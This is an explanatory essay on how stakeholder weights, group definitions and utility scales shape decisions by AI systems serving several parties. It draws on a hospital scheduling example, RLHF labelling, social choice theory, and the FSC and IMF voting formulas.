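# Setting stakeholder weights for AI systems that serve several parties

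## What a stakeholder weight is and what it changes

A stakeholder weight is a number that sets how much one party counts relative to the others when a single decision has to serve them all. A party, or stakeholder, is a person, group or organisation whose interests or opinions the decision-maker intends to consider. Companies use such weights when they count votes by shares held, and federations use them when they give member states seats by formula. Weights matter for AI because one system, with one set of instructions and one course of training, often has to serve people who want different things from it.

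Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to schedule appointments. Four parties have a stake: patients, clinicians, managers and the insurer that pays for the care. The hospital must choose between two policies. Policy A offers evening appointments and lets patients rebook at short notice, while policy B keeps to fixed daytime clinics. The hospital has rated how good each outcome is for each party with a number between 0 and 1, called a utility.

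| Party | Utility under A | Utility under B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Clinicians | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Managers | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Insurer | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The simplest way to get from four utilities to one decision is a weighted sum. Write w_i for the weight of party i and u_i(x) for its utility under policy x. Then

W(x) = sum of w_i × u_i(x),

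where the weights add up to 1 and the policy with the higher W wins. With equal weights of 1/4, A scores 0.525 and B scores 0.65, so the hospital adopts B. Now give patients 1/2 and each of the other parties 1/6. A scores 0.65, B scores 0.60, and the hospital adopts A. Nobody's utility has changed, and nobody has learned anything new about evening clinics.

The last column of the table shows why the choice switches. W(A) − W(B) is 0.4 times the patients' weight, minus 0.3 times the clinicians', minus 0.5 times the managers' and minus 0.1 times the insurer's. Moving weight from managers to patients therefore changes the result almost twice as much as moving the same weight from the insurer to patients. The choice flips when the patients' weight is somewhere between 1/4 and 1/2, and finding that point is part of testing a set of weights. If all four parties had preferred the same option, the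 differences would all have the same sign and no set of weights could change the decision.

The sum also treats 0.1 of utility for a patient as equal to 0.1 for a manager. That assumption needs its own defence, and so does adding utilities at all. Economists usually justify the addition with a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Interests, opinions and goals

The weights in the hospital sum are weights on interests, so they multiply what a party gains or loses, whether or not anyone asks for its view. A weight on opinions multiplies a party's judgement of what should be done, much like giving that party a certain number of votes. *Lark* (2025), a design for AI agents that choose strategies for several stakeholders, weights opinions. Each stakeholder ranks the k candidate strategies, and each strategy earns k minus its rank in points, multiplied by that stakeholder's influence weight.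 The influence weights add up to 1.

The hospital example has two policies, so under that rule a party's first choice earns one point and its second choice none. With the weights that favoured patients, A gets 1/2 from the patients and B gets 1/6 from each of the other three parties, so the policies tie. The same four weights led to A when they were applied to interests. Applied to opinions, they produce a tie because a ranking does not record that the insurer hardly cares which policy wins. *Lark* loses this information because it uses rankings to avoid comparing one party's gain with another's.

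One way to combine the two kinds is to give people votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) discusses this sort of weighting, which is meant to stop a large group with little at stake from overriding a small group that bears the consequences. In the hospital, the stakes are 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, so patients hold 4 votes out of 13 and B wins by 9 to 4. This is equivalent to the equal-weight sum and has the same problem. Managers hold the most votes only because someone has put their budget and a patient's access to care on one scale. *The Axiom of Consent* concedes that stakes can be incomparable, uncertain or strategically reported, and that a money measure can miss dignity and irreversible harm. Under a unanimity rule, the size of a stake does not matter, because anyone with any stake holds a veto.

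Criterion weights are different again, because they set how much one goal, such as speed or safety, counts against other goals. Real scheduling software uses them. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that predict each patient's chance of turning up, use those predictions to double-book some slots, and pick the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of patient waiting time, provider idle time and provider overtime. Those three weights apply to goals rather than to patients, clinicians and managers. The sum includes overall waiting time, regardless of which patients wait. In the United States, Black patients have historically missed more appointments, for reasons related to income, so the software predicts lower attendance for them and gives them the slots with longer waits.

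Adjusting the three criterion weights cannot add Black patients as a party, so Shanklin and colleagues change what the software minimises, for instance by requiring that Black and non-Black patients have the same probability of a longer wait. They report that one of their four approaches removed the gap while staying almost as accurate as the existing systems.

One design can use both kinds of weight. In *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, seven stakeholder groups, from regulators to affected communities, each propose criterion weights for a list of risks. A second formula then gives each group a stakeholder weight, based partly on scores for its expertise and for the impact on it. Each score has a multiplier that can differ between groups, so whoever sets the multipliers is setting the stakeholder weights.

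### How feedback shapes a model

A large language model, or LLM, first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. That alone gives a system that reproduces whatever the text contained, harmful material included, so developers train it further on judgements of its outputs. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out in four steps:

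1. People hired as labellers, also called annotators, rank different outputs of the model.
2. Where several labellers judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements, e.g. by majority.
3. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that can give any output a score.
4. Further training adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to make the comparisons. An LLM judge is any language model that scores another model's outputs, often to supply the training signal. A judge that gives one overall score to an answer affecting several parties has to weigh those parties against each other, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found these weights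 unstable.

Weights can enter at any of these points, beginning with the role a labeller is given. Coyne distinguishes three roles. As an extension of the designers, a labeller guesses what the designers would have said, and the designers may overrule the guess. The labeller's own view has no weight. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes labellers in this role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected labellers by how often the labellers agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%. As a source of evidence, a labeller counts because they are reliable about some fact, or typical of a community whose opinion the designers want to estimate. As an authority, a labeller counts because they belong to a representative group that is entitled to decide, even if its decision is wrong.

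A hundred labellers with one vote each may thus hold all the weight or none of it, depending on the role the designers intended for them. Many instructions don't specify that role. Coyne points out that labellers told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words.

### Weights that nobody chose

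A designer uncomfortable with these choices may prefer to set no weights. In the hospital, that means adding up the utilities as they stand, which gives each party a weight of 1/4 and leads to a decision for B. Equal weighting can also be done in more than one way. Equal weight per party gives one insurer as much weight as thousands of patients together, whereas equal weight per person gives the insurer almost none. Population surveys weight each person equally. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a population's distribution of answers as a weighted sum over its groups, with each group's share of the population as its weight. A model trained to match that total has adopted those weights, and it can match the total while getting every group wrong. In their hypothetical case, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size favour an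 option, and a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

Labelling data raise the same question about units. If every comparison counts equally, labellers who do more comparisons have more influence, whereas averaging within each labeller first gives every labeller equal weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports one statistic computed both ways, and the results differ by less than one point in every category, so the choice hardly mattered in that dataset. It would matter a good deal if a few people supplied most of the data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work on annotation for a separate bias in majority voting among labellers, which can under-represent some social groups and pass that imbalance on to models trained on the results.

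Giving each person one vote does not give their interests equal weight. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a case with two groups choosing between a new option and the status quo, which has utility 0. The new option is worth +1 to 70% of people and −M to the other 30%, where M can be arbitrarily large. If M is 10, average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the new option is bad by that measure. But the reward model learns from choices, which are usually assumed to be somewhat noisy. Under the standard assumption, people who gain 1 pick the new option about 73% of the time, and the other 30% almost never pick it. Overall it wins 0.7 × 0.73, or about 51%, of comparisons, and the reward model gives it a positive score. Raising M to 1,000 has almost no effect, because the 30% already reject the new option nearly every time.

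They prove the general version for one standard type of data, showing that ordinary reward-model training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences that gives less weight to people with strong, consistent preferences and more to those who waver. The practical importance of this is less clear. In simulations with artificial personas calibrated to real users, the standard method disagreed with the population's average preference in 12% of cases, which is a real distortion but much less severe than the extreme example.

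A finished model can also apply an implicit weight, meaning one that nobody has stated. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied emergency triage, where a model can miss an emergency or send someone to hospital needlessly. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, asked separately for a recommendation, and inferred the trade-off between the two errors that best explained its answers. If a missed emergency is r times as bad as a needless referral, the model should refer whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + r), which is 50% for r = 1 and about 9% for r = 10. On its face r is a criterion weight, but because the two errors affect different people, it also works as an implicit weight between the patient and whoever pays for or staffs the emergency department.

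When no priorities were stated, the implied ratio varied widely between models, and within a model it shifted with the amount of reasoning allowed. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service tested in an earlier study, had caught only 48% of clear emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of other cases. Other model families caught 94% to 100%, with false alarms between 12% and 28%. Yet all the models the researchers ran themselves, including the one reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, were very good at ranking cases by urgency. Yamin and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from the implicit trade-off rather than diagnostic skill. They could not rerun the original service, and the trade-off does not account for all of its misses. Telling the underlying model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%,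 with no increase in needless referrals.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, measured the implied stakeholder weights of an open model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, before and after its developer trained it on instructions and feedback. Each version ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority, fifty times for each of eight business decisions. Before that training, shareholders came first in 69% of rankings and customers in 8%. Afterwards, the figures were 28% and 42%.

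Park turned each ranking into weights by a points system and measured their distance from equal weights by adding up the gaps. The distance was 0.316 before training and 0.300 after. Since the points system cannot produce a distance above 0.4, both versions were far from equal, and training had mainly changed which stakeholders the model favoured. This is one small model on deliberately generic scenarios, so the percentages will not apply to current systems. The reversal still shows that neither version was a neutral starting point.

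### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sorts the choices behind any such system into three kinds. Standing concerns who is included, and a party without standing has a weight of zero. Measurement concerns how the designer finds out what each party values. Aggregation concerns how those values are combined into one. Baum argues that designers can't stay out of ethics by having an AI follow society's views, because society has no single view, only different aggregate views that depend on how these three decisions are made.

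His examples show that each decision changes the outcome. If a self-driving car learns its speed from its occupants, the people outside who breathe its exhaust have no standing. An environmentalist who drives fast will get a fast car if the system watches her drive, and an economical one if it asks her how she ought to drive. His example for aggregation is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter. Every message counted, so a vocal minority who kept coming back taught it to post obscenities that many others did not want.

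Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI alignment should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into one decision. They asked which people should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options. Option C wins if rankings earn points, A wins if the rule eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, and B wins under a rule based on head-to-head majorities. Every voter has the same weight under all three rules, so a set of weights determines the outcome only once someone has also chosen the aggregation rule.

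Conitzer and colleagues also discuss anonymity, the usual democratic requirement that swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result, which rules out all weighted voting. They leave open whether AI developers should follow it, since some evaluators are more experienced than others and some only repeat their neighbours' views. They add that ethical principles can also serve as voters that rank a system's outputs, in which case a voter's weight is a criterion weight.

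Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, disagree with the 2024 paper and agree with Seth Baum. They distinguish between combining different people's interests (weights on interests), combining different kinds of value, such as privacy and truth (criterion weights), and combining people's judgements (weights on opinions). They argue that polling people's judgements cannot replace the first two tasks, and that it moves the moral choices into the design of the poll, where they are harder to see.

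The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Conitzer and colleagues never claimed that a voting rule would make those choices. Seth Baum explains why no procedure can. People can vote on who gets to vote, as when men voted to enfranchise women, but some people must already have a vote. If the hospital asked its patients, clinicians, managers and insurer to choose the weights together, it would already have decided that the insurer gets a vote and patients' families do not.

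## Deciding who the parties are and what entitles them to weight

The choice of parties can change a decision even when all parties have equal weight. With all four parties on the hospital's list, policy B wins. If the hospital excludes its managers, who run the scheduling assistant, the other three parties hold 1/3 each, and policies A and B tie at 0.6. If it also excludes the insurer, A wins by 0.65 to 0.60.

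### Who belongs on the list

Organisations often identify stakeholders by working down a list of shareholders, funders, users, customers and campaign groups, according to *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide to consulting people about AI systems by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and SocietyInside. Such lists can miss people who are affected by a system but never use it. The guide suggests starting with the people the system affects most and working outwards. It offers six tests: who feels the effects directly, who feels them indirectly, who might feel them in particular circumstances, whose help the project needs, who has expertise, and who has relevant experience.

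In the hospital, the system directly affects patients and clinicians. It indirectly affects the relatives who drive patients to appointments, and the receptionists and cleaners who would have to stay for evening clinics. People who are not yet ill could also lose out if short-notice rebooking leaves slots empty and new patients wait longer.

Only the tests about effects bear on how much weight a party's interests get. Expertise and experience bear, at most, on the weight given to its opinions. A researcher who has studied hospital scheduling for twenty years, for example, may have nothing to gain or lose from evening clinics. A union that could block evening shifts passes the test for help because the hospital needs its cooperation. That is a good reason to talk to the union early, but it doesn't make its members' evenings more valuable than anyone else's.

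The guide also asks designers to plot each group by impact and influence. Migrants who face automated risk assessments at a border rank high on impact and low on influence, while large AI companies rank high on both. Standing should depend on impact, since influence mostly predicts whose interests will get attention anyway.

### People who cannot answer

About a quarter of all people are under 15, and elections routinely exclude them. Baum thinks that leaving children out may do limited harm as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. That seems right for most appointment times, but it is less convincing when a parent and child want different things, such as when a teenager needs an appointment that a parent doesn't know about.

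Future people cannot speak for themselves, and they have no parents present to speak for them. People tend to value future events less than present ones, so Baum expects an AI that learns only from living people to give later generations little consideration. But if each future person counted as much as each living one, future people could hold nearly all the weight, because they could vastly outnumber everyone alive. If advanced AIs ever had standing, anyone able to copy them could likewise multiply the AIs' votes. Whether they should have standing is contested. Baum cites a legal scholar who would grant legal standing to self-conscious AIs that meet certain other criteria, and a computer scientist who replies that nobody should build such systems. A head count gives no usable weight in any of these cases, so someone has to choose one.

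The usual way to include people who cannot answer is through a proxy who speaks for them. ECNL and SocietyInside list representative organisations, researchers, family members and carers as possible proxies. A proxy can report what a child or a future patient would probably want, but appointing one does not determine how much that party counts. Proxies also have their own interests. A father who asks for evening appointments on his daughter's behalf may be thinking of his job, so the value profile should record whose interest each answer describes.

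Designers may want to exclude some people who can state their preferences, such as those whose preferences are cruel or dangerous. Baum points out that someone then has to define this group, and that ideas of madness have changed dramatically over time. The distinction between interests and opinions helps here, because a hospital can ignore a violent patient's views on how to treat staff and still count that patient's need for treatment.

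### The operator and the developer

The hospital example counts managers as a party. Similarly, the charity 412 Food Rescue counted its own staff when it helped to design an algorithm for allocating donated food, and *The Last Vote* includes industry among its seven groups. By contrast, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) leaves out whoever controls or develops the system, typically a company. It treats an AI system as a voting rule that turns stakeholders' stated preferences into an output, and it excludes the company because the company ultimately decides what the rule is, which gives it means of influence that no other party has.

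This guards against counting the operator twice. If managers hold 1/4 of the weight and also choose the software, estimate everyone's utilities and can switch the system off, their influence is much greater than 1/4. Similarly, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a membership body that sets standards for responsible forestry, bars its staff from membership to prevent conflicts of interest, under its *Statutes* as amended in 2014. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Baum quotes, took a middle position in 2004, writing that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, which would still leave them one vote each.

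However, an operator left off the list still has influence. Bachmann and colleagues assume that a system's task places hard limits on its output, and that stakeholders may not be fully aware of them. An operator can build its preferences into those limits. Managers with a weight of zero could rule out policy A by announcing that the building closes at five, however much weight the patients had. A stated weight is at least visible and bounded. Operators can also have legitimate interests, since a hospital that overspends will treat fewer people next year.

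Bachmann and colleagues want to measure how far a system responds to people who do not control it, so they have to leave the controller out. A hospital writing a value profile has a different task, and it can count the managers' own gains and losses, such as their workload. It can enter a budget overrun as a loss to the patients who would go without care. The profile should list any fixed limit, such as closing time, as a limit and give the reason for it. The company that sold the software has a much weaker claim, because its interest in A or B is commercial and it can protect that interest in its contract.

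### Who turns up

A party can be listed as a stakeholder and still be left out of the process. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 AI projects that involved outside participants and interviewed five researchers about how they had found participants. The projects mostly recruited the system's users, or people who supplied or labelled data. Researchers usually contacted participants first, most often through organisations, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks.

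Projects often left out the people who were hardest to reach. One project built a tool for healthcare workers and did not recruit patients, partly because patients were hard to engage and less directly connected to the tool. An interviewee regretted omitting a group from another project and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none, although including the group could have added years to the project, partly because of ethics approval. A different interviewee made cold calls to avoid hearing only from people with the same interests, although existing contacts would have been much more likely to agree to take part.

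Kim and colleagues chose the 37 projects for variety and already knew the researchers they interviewed, so their study can't show how common each practice is. It does explain how people who are easy to reach gain influence. Suppose patients hold 1/4 of the hospital's weight, and the hospital learns what they want from a patients' forum that meets on Tuesday mornings. The people who attend are mostly retired and quite like daytime clinics. The patients' weight is still 1/4, but it now supports policy B. Survey statisticians can correct for some imbalances of this kind if at least some people from the underrepresented groups have answered.

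### Where one group ends and another begins

When each group gets equal weight, the number of groups matters as much as who is in them. If the hospital splits clinicians into doctors and nurses, there are five parties with a weight of 1/5 each, and clinicians' joint weight rises from 1/4 to 2/5. If doctors and nurses have the same utilities, B's lead grows from 0.125 to 0.16.

If clinicians instead stay whole and patients are split into children, working-age adults and pensioners, there are six parties with 1/6 each. Patients together hold 1/2, and A wins by 0.65 to 0.60. These are the same weights that favoured patients in the first version of the example, but this time nobody has proposed to favour them, and the hospital can truthfully say that it treats every group equally.

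Baum compares this to gerrymandering, in which a political party draws electoral districts to its own advantage. It can also happen unintentionally. Bachmann and colleagues illustrate their model with a chatbot that helps secondary-school pupils find degree courses. Its ten stakeholders are the education authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions, each of which wants the chatbot to promote its own agenda. With equal weights, the institutions would hold 80% of the total weight. The pupils who ask the questions are not among the ten, even though Bachmann and colleagues define stakeholders as everyone affected. A designer could easily draw up a real list in the same way.

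The main reason to split a group is that its members want different things. Nurses and doctors may, for example, if nurses work most of the evening shifts while doctors see private patients elsewhere. One way to prevent a split from increasing the group's total weight is to fix that total first, so that doctors and nurses share 1/4 however many subgroups there are. The designer still has to defend the choice of top-level groups.

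### Counting people or counting groups

Many AI designs leave the choice of weights to whoever uses them. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes testing AI models in a way that reflects several groups' priorities. The method multiplies each group's preferences by an importance weight, which Waggoner suggests could be based on population size or institutional priority. In a hospital, population size would favour patients, while institutional priority might well favour managers.

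Suppose there are 9,000 patients, 900 clinicians, 90 managers and 10 insurance staff. The table gives their weights under three rules that use only the size or the number of the groups. The last row applies each set of weights to the utilities from the original example.

| Party | People | Equal per person | By square root of size | Equal per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
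| Clinicians | 900 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Managers | 90 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Insurer | 10 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| **A's lead over B** | | **+0.33** | **+0.17** | **−0.13** |

All three rules make a group's weight proportional to n^k, where n is its size. The exponent k is 1 for equal weight per person, 1/2 for the square-root rule and 0 for equal weight per group. In this example the decision changes from B to A when k rises above about 0.21, so a hospital that takes even modest account of group size will choose A.

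Equal weight per person rests on the idea that nobody's interests matter more than anyone else's. Splitting a group also leaves its total weight unchanged, because 300 doctors and 600 nurses still add up to 900 people. The main objection is what Baum calls "tyranny of the majority". With 0.9 of the weight, patients will usually prevail, even on clinicians' working hours. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a partial remedy for systems that make many decisions, which is to let a group with 9% of the weight influence at least 9% of the decisions.

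Organisations are also hard to count. The insurer's 10 staff are a poor measure of its interests, since its customers ultimately pay for evening clinics. If it has 200,000 customers and the head count uses them instead of the staff, the insurer's weight rises from 0.001 to about 0.95. The hospital would then have to estimate the loss for each customer separately, and that loss would presumably be far smaller than 0.1.

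Equal weight per group protects small groups from large ones. In the United States, each state has two senators regardless of population, a compromise the founders made in 1787 to protect small states. But equal group weights make individuals count very unequally. In the hospital, one member of the insurer's staff would carry as much weight as 900 patients. This rule is also the easiest to manipulate by choosing how to draw the groups.

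The square-root rule has its own derivation, which the British scientist Lionel Penrose published in 1946, although it looks like a compromise between these two. Suppose each group takes an internal vote and then casts all its weight as a block. If its n members vote independently, as if by tossing coins, one member's vote decides the internal result with probability of about √(2/(πn)). That is 2.7% for each of the 900 clinicians and 0.84% for each of the 9,000 patients. Because a clinician is about three times as likely to decide how their group votes, the patients' block needs about three times the clinicians' chance of deciding the final result to give a patient and a clinician the same influence on it. √9,000 is about three times √900.

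The argument depends heavily on the assumption that people vote like independent coin tosses. Patients who want evening appointments mostly want them for the same reasons, and when opinions within a group are correlated, the case for weights closer to population size is stronger. Penrose's rule also concerns voting power, which is how often a block decides the result, and a block's power can differ greatly from its weight. With 0.69 of the weight, patients would win every simple-majority vote on their own, and the clinicians' 0.22 would never affect the result.

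The derivation also doesn't apply to a sum of interests, which has no blocks and no internal votes. If 9,000 patients each gain 0.4, their total gain is 9,000 times 0.4, with no reason to take a square root. A designer can still choose the square-root rule as a compromise, but would need a separate justification for it. The rule also only partly protects against splitting. If the clinicians split into two groups of 450, their combined weight would rise from 0.22 to 0.28.

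### Stake, need, contribution, knowledge and authority

Weight can also be based on what people stand to lose, what they bring or what position they hold. The argument for weighting by stake is that people should have more say over decisions that affect them more. Bachmann and colleagues accept this, so they hesitate to require that all voters count the same. Stakes are hard to compare, and they can also be counted twice. The hospital's utilities already include the patients' gain of 0.4 and the insurer's smaller loss of 0.1. If the hospital also sets the weights in proportion to the size of these changes, each party's stake enters the sum squared. Stake is a sensible ground for weighting opinions, because votes leave it out, but weights on interests don't need to reflect it if carefully measured utilities already do.

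Need is separate from stakes, because two people can have the same amount at stake while one is much worse off. Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. An evening appointment might therefore count for more when given to a cleaner who loses pay for every missed hour than when given to an office worker with flexible hours, even if both gain equally. The main objection is that someone has to define need, and every party then has a reason to present itself as needy. Need also varies within a party. Giving all patients more weight helps the office worker as much as the cleaner, so a hospital that cares about need should probably define smaller groups or weight individual cases.

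Companies give votes to shareholders on the basis of contribution. Those who supply the resources lose out when decisions are bad, and they may leave if they have no say. In the hospital, this would favour the insurer, which pays for the care and barely minds which policy is chosen. The usual objection is that weighting by contribution turns wealth into influence. But money isn't the only contribution. Bachmann and colleagues note that people who supply data, for example by solving the puzzles that websites use to detect bots, often do not see this as valuable or as work, and typically get neither pay nor a say. If contribution earns weight, patients whose past appointments trained the scheduling model have a claim too.

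Knowledge is a reason to give people more weight when it makes them more likely to be right. This works best for questions with a correct answer, such as how many patients will miss an appointment. It doesn't show that a knowledgeable person's interests matter more. A doctor may predict the effects of evening clinics better than a porter does, but that doesn't make the doctor's free evening worth more. Baum gives a reason to be cautious about any ranking by intellect. If humans should count for more than animals because their minds are more sophisticated, then by the same argument humans should count for less than a sufficiently advanced AI.

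Legal authority is a practical basis for assigning weight because the designer doesn't have to invent one. A regulator or a hospital board may already have the right to decide and a duty to answer for the result. But the law seldom sets a numerical weight. It more often gives a party a veto or a protected minimum, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment or a limit on working hours. These belong in the system as constraints, because a weighted sum can't represent them properly. The law can also leave out people who matter, including those who will need the hospital in twenty years.

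### Two institutions with formula weights

FSC has used fixed weights for many years. According to FSC's *Governance* page, its more than 1,000 members are divided among environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from the global North and global South each hold half the votes. Within each half, organisations hold 90% and individuals 10%. According to the 2014 statutes, the chambers keep different interests in balance without limiting the number of members.

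The organisations in each of the six halves therefore share 15% of all votes. If one half had 10 organisations and another had 100, each organisation in the smaller half would hold 1.5% of the votes, ten times the 0.15% held by each in the larger. FSC accepts this inequality to keep the groups balanced, and states in its statutes that new members dilute the votes of existing ones. However many timber companies joined, the economic chamber would never have more than a third of the votes.

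The chambers have more power than their weights alone would give them. Under the 2014 statutes, a motion needed a majority in every chamber as well as two-thirds of all votes, so half of one chamber, with a sixth of the total vote, could block any motion. Changing the chambers' shares to 40%, 40% and 20% would have left each with the same veto.

The chambers also show why grouping remains contentious. The 2014 statutes spread Indigenous organisations across the economic, social and environmental chambers according to each organisation's main orientation. For the 2025 General Assembly, FSC's *Motions Outcomes* page lists a motion to create a fourth, Indigenous chamber and another to adjust the voting percentages of individuals and organisations. If a fourth chamber received an equal share of the vote, each existing chamber's share would fall from 33.3% to 25%. If the rule requiring a majority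 in every chamber also applied to the new one, Indigenous members would gain a veto.

The agenda rules also mattered. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed keeping a ban on new motions during the assembly week, with an exception only for the Indigenous chamber. FSC reported after the assembly that members did pass a motion on the criteria for assigning newcomers to the existing chambers.

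The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, uses a formula based on economic data. Each member has a quota that determines what it pays in, how much it can borrow and most of its votes. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, sets out the formula's main part:

0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves

Each variable is a country's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP adjusted for price differences. Openness adds up a country's current payments to and receipts from abroad, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The formula then raises the sum to the power 0.95 and rescales it, which slightly narrows the gaps between countries. A country whose sum is 100 times another's gets about 79 times the other's share, while a square-root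 rule would give it 10 times.

The four numbers are criterion weights used to calculate stakeholder weights, and they combine several grounds for giving a party weight. GDP and reserves mainly reflect what a country can contribute, openness reflects its stake in the world economy, and variability reflects how likely it is to need a loan. On this reading, contribution gets 0.55, stake 0.30 and need 0.15. These proportions are a political settlement, and the data could not show that they are right.

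IMF members use the formula to guide negotiations over quotas, but it doesn't determine the result. In March 2024 the Atlantic Council noted that members' actual shares dated from a 2010 review and did not match the shares calculated from newer data. The IMF (2025) has since updated the data for its current formula to 2023. This changes the calculated shares, but the actual shares stay the same until members agree to change them.

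The formula doesn't determine voting power either. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Leech, who found that the power of the United States is much greater than its share of the votes. Major decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5%, so it can block them alone.

### Seven groups and their constants

*The Last Vote* applies the same approach to AI. Its formula for the seven groups' weights first gives group k a score:

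u_k = α_k × log p(θ* | group k) + β_k × expertise_k + γ_k × impact_k

It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the seven weights add up to 1. θ* stands for the settings of a model that rates the severity of AI incidents, fitted to past cases. The first term appears to give more weight to groups whose view of risk fits that model, which would leave less for a group with an unusual view.

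In their paper, Subramanyam Sahoo and Aditi Chhawacharia set α at 1 for every group, allow β to range from 0.5 to 1.5 and γ from 0.8 to 2.0, and say that γ should be highest for affected communities. They chose these figures and do not derive any of them.

The ranges are wide enough to change which group counts for more. Suppose the first term is equal for everyone and scores run from 0 to 1. Affected communities score 0.2 for expertise and 1 for impact, while technical experts score 1 and 0.2. If every multiplier were 1, the two groups would have equal weight. If experts instead have a β of 1.5 and a γ of 0.8, and communities have a β of 0.5 and a γ of 2.0, communities get about 1.6 times the experts' weight. If the communities' γ drops to 1.0, which can still be the highest of the seven, experts get about 1.75 times the communities' weight.

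The paper also doesn't specify a scale for the scores, and because the formula uses exponentials, the choice of scale strongly affects the result. If the same scores ran from 0 to 10, the communities' advantage in the first case would grow from 1.6 times to about 80 times.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia reply to critics of such scoring that all risk assessment involves political choices, and that a published formula at least lets people challenge them. That is a fair point, and the calculation above depends on it. But while they propose that stakeholders deliberate over the weights of individual risks, they describe no such process for revising α, β and γ in response to a challenge. They also plan to test the weighting against past failures, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Those tests could show whether a given set of weights would have triggered a warning in time, but not whether affected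 communities are entitled to more weight than industry.

The paper explains its choice of groups even less. If all seven groups had equal scores, each would hold 1/7 of the weight. Public bodies would then hold 2/7, because democratic institutions and regulators count separately, while all of industry would hold 1/7. The main text includes international partners among the seven, but the list accompanying the formula replaces them with regulators.

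When the groups cannot resolve a disagreement, the proposal adopts the most protective assessment from directly affected communities. In those cases the communities effectively hold all the weight, regardless of what the formula gave them. One limitation Sahoo and Chhawacharia list is that the proposal has no clear method for identifying who legitimately represents those communities.

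## Putting the parties' gains on a common scale

Even after a hospital has decided who counts and why, it can't use its weights until it knows how 0.1 of utility for one party compares with 0.1 for another. Suppose the patients had rated outcomes from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1. Policy A's advantage for them would be 1.2 rather than 0.4, and with equal weights A would beat B by 0.075. The hospital would also choose A if it kept the old scale but gave patients 1/2 of the weight and each other party 1/6. Stretching a party's scale has the same effect as raising its weight, because the sum depends only on the product of the two.

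The parties' own choices can't determine the right scale. Economists often use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which they define through lotteries. An outcome has a utility of 0.5 for a party that is indifferent between getting it for certain and tossing a fair coin for its best outcome (1) or its worst (0). If we triple all of a party's utilities, or add 10 to each, the new numbers fit its choices equally well. Deciding how large one party's unit is relative to another's therefore requires a separate judgement, called an interpersonal comparison.

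Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) separates comparing how well off people are from comparing how much they would gain. Someone who gives a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most is comparing gains. A rule that favours whoever is worst off requires comparing how well off people are. The weighted sum requires comparing only gains, since adding 10 to all the patients' utilities raises the scores of A and B equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The hospital therefore has to judge whether evening clinics matter more to patients than fixed clinics matter to managers, but not whether patients are happier than managers.

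Some economists, most influentially Lionel Robbins in 1932, have denied that comparing one person's gains with another's means anything, because nobody can look into another person's mind. Harsanyi replied that people can estimate what someone else would feel from that person's circumstances, tastes and background. These estimates will often be wrong, especially when the two people's lives differ greatly, but that doesn't make them meaningless.

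### Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1

A common shortcut is to give every party's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. With only two policies, patients then have 1 for A and 0 for B, and every other party has 0 for A and 1 for B. The insurer's preference for B, originally 0.1, now counts as much as the patients' preference for A, originally 0.4. Under the weights that favoured patients, A and B tie, as they did when *Lark*'s rule used rankings.

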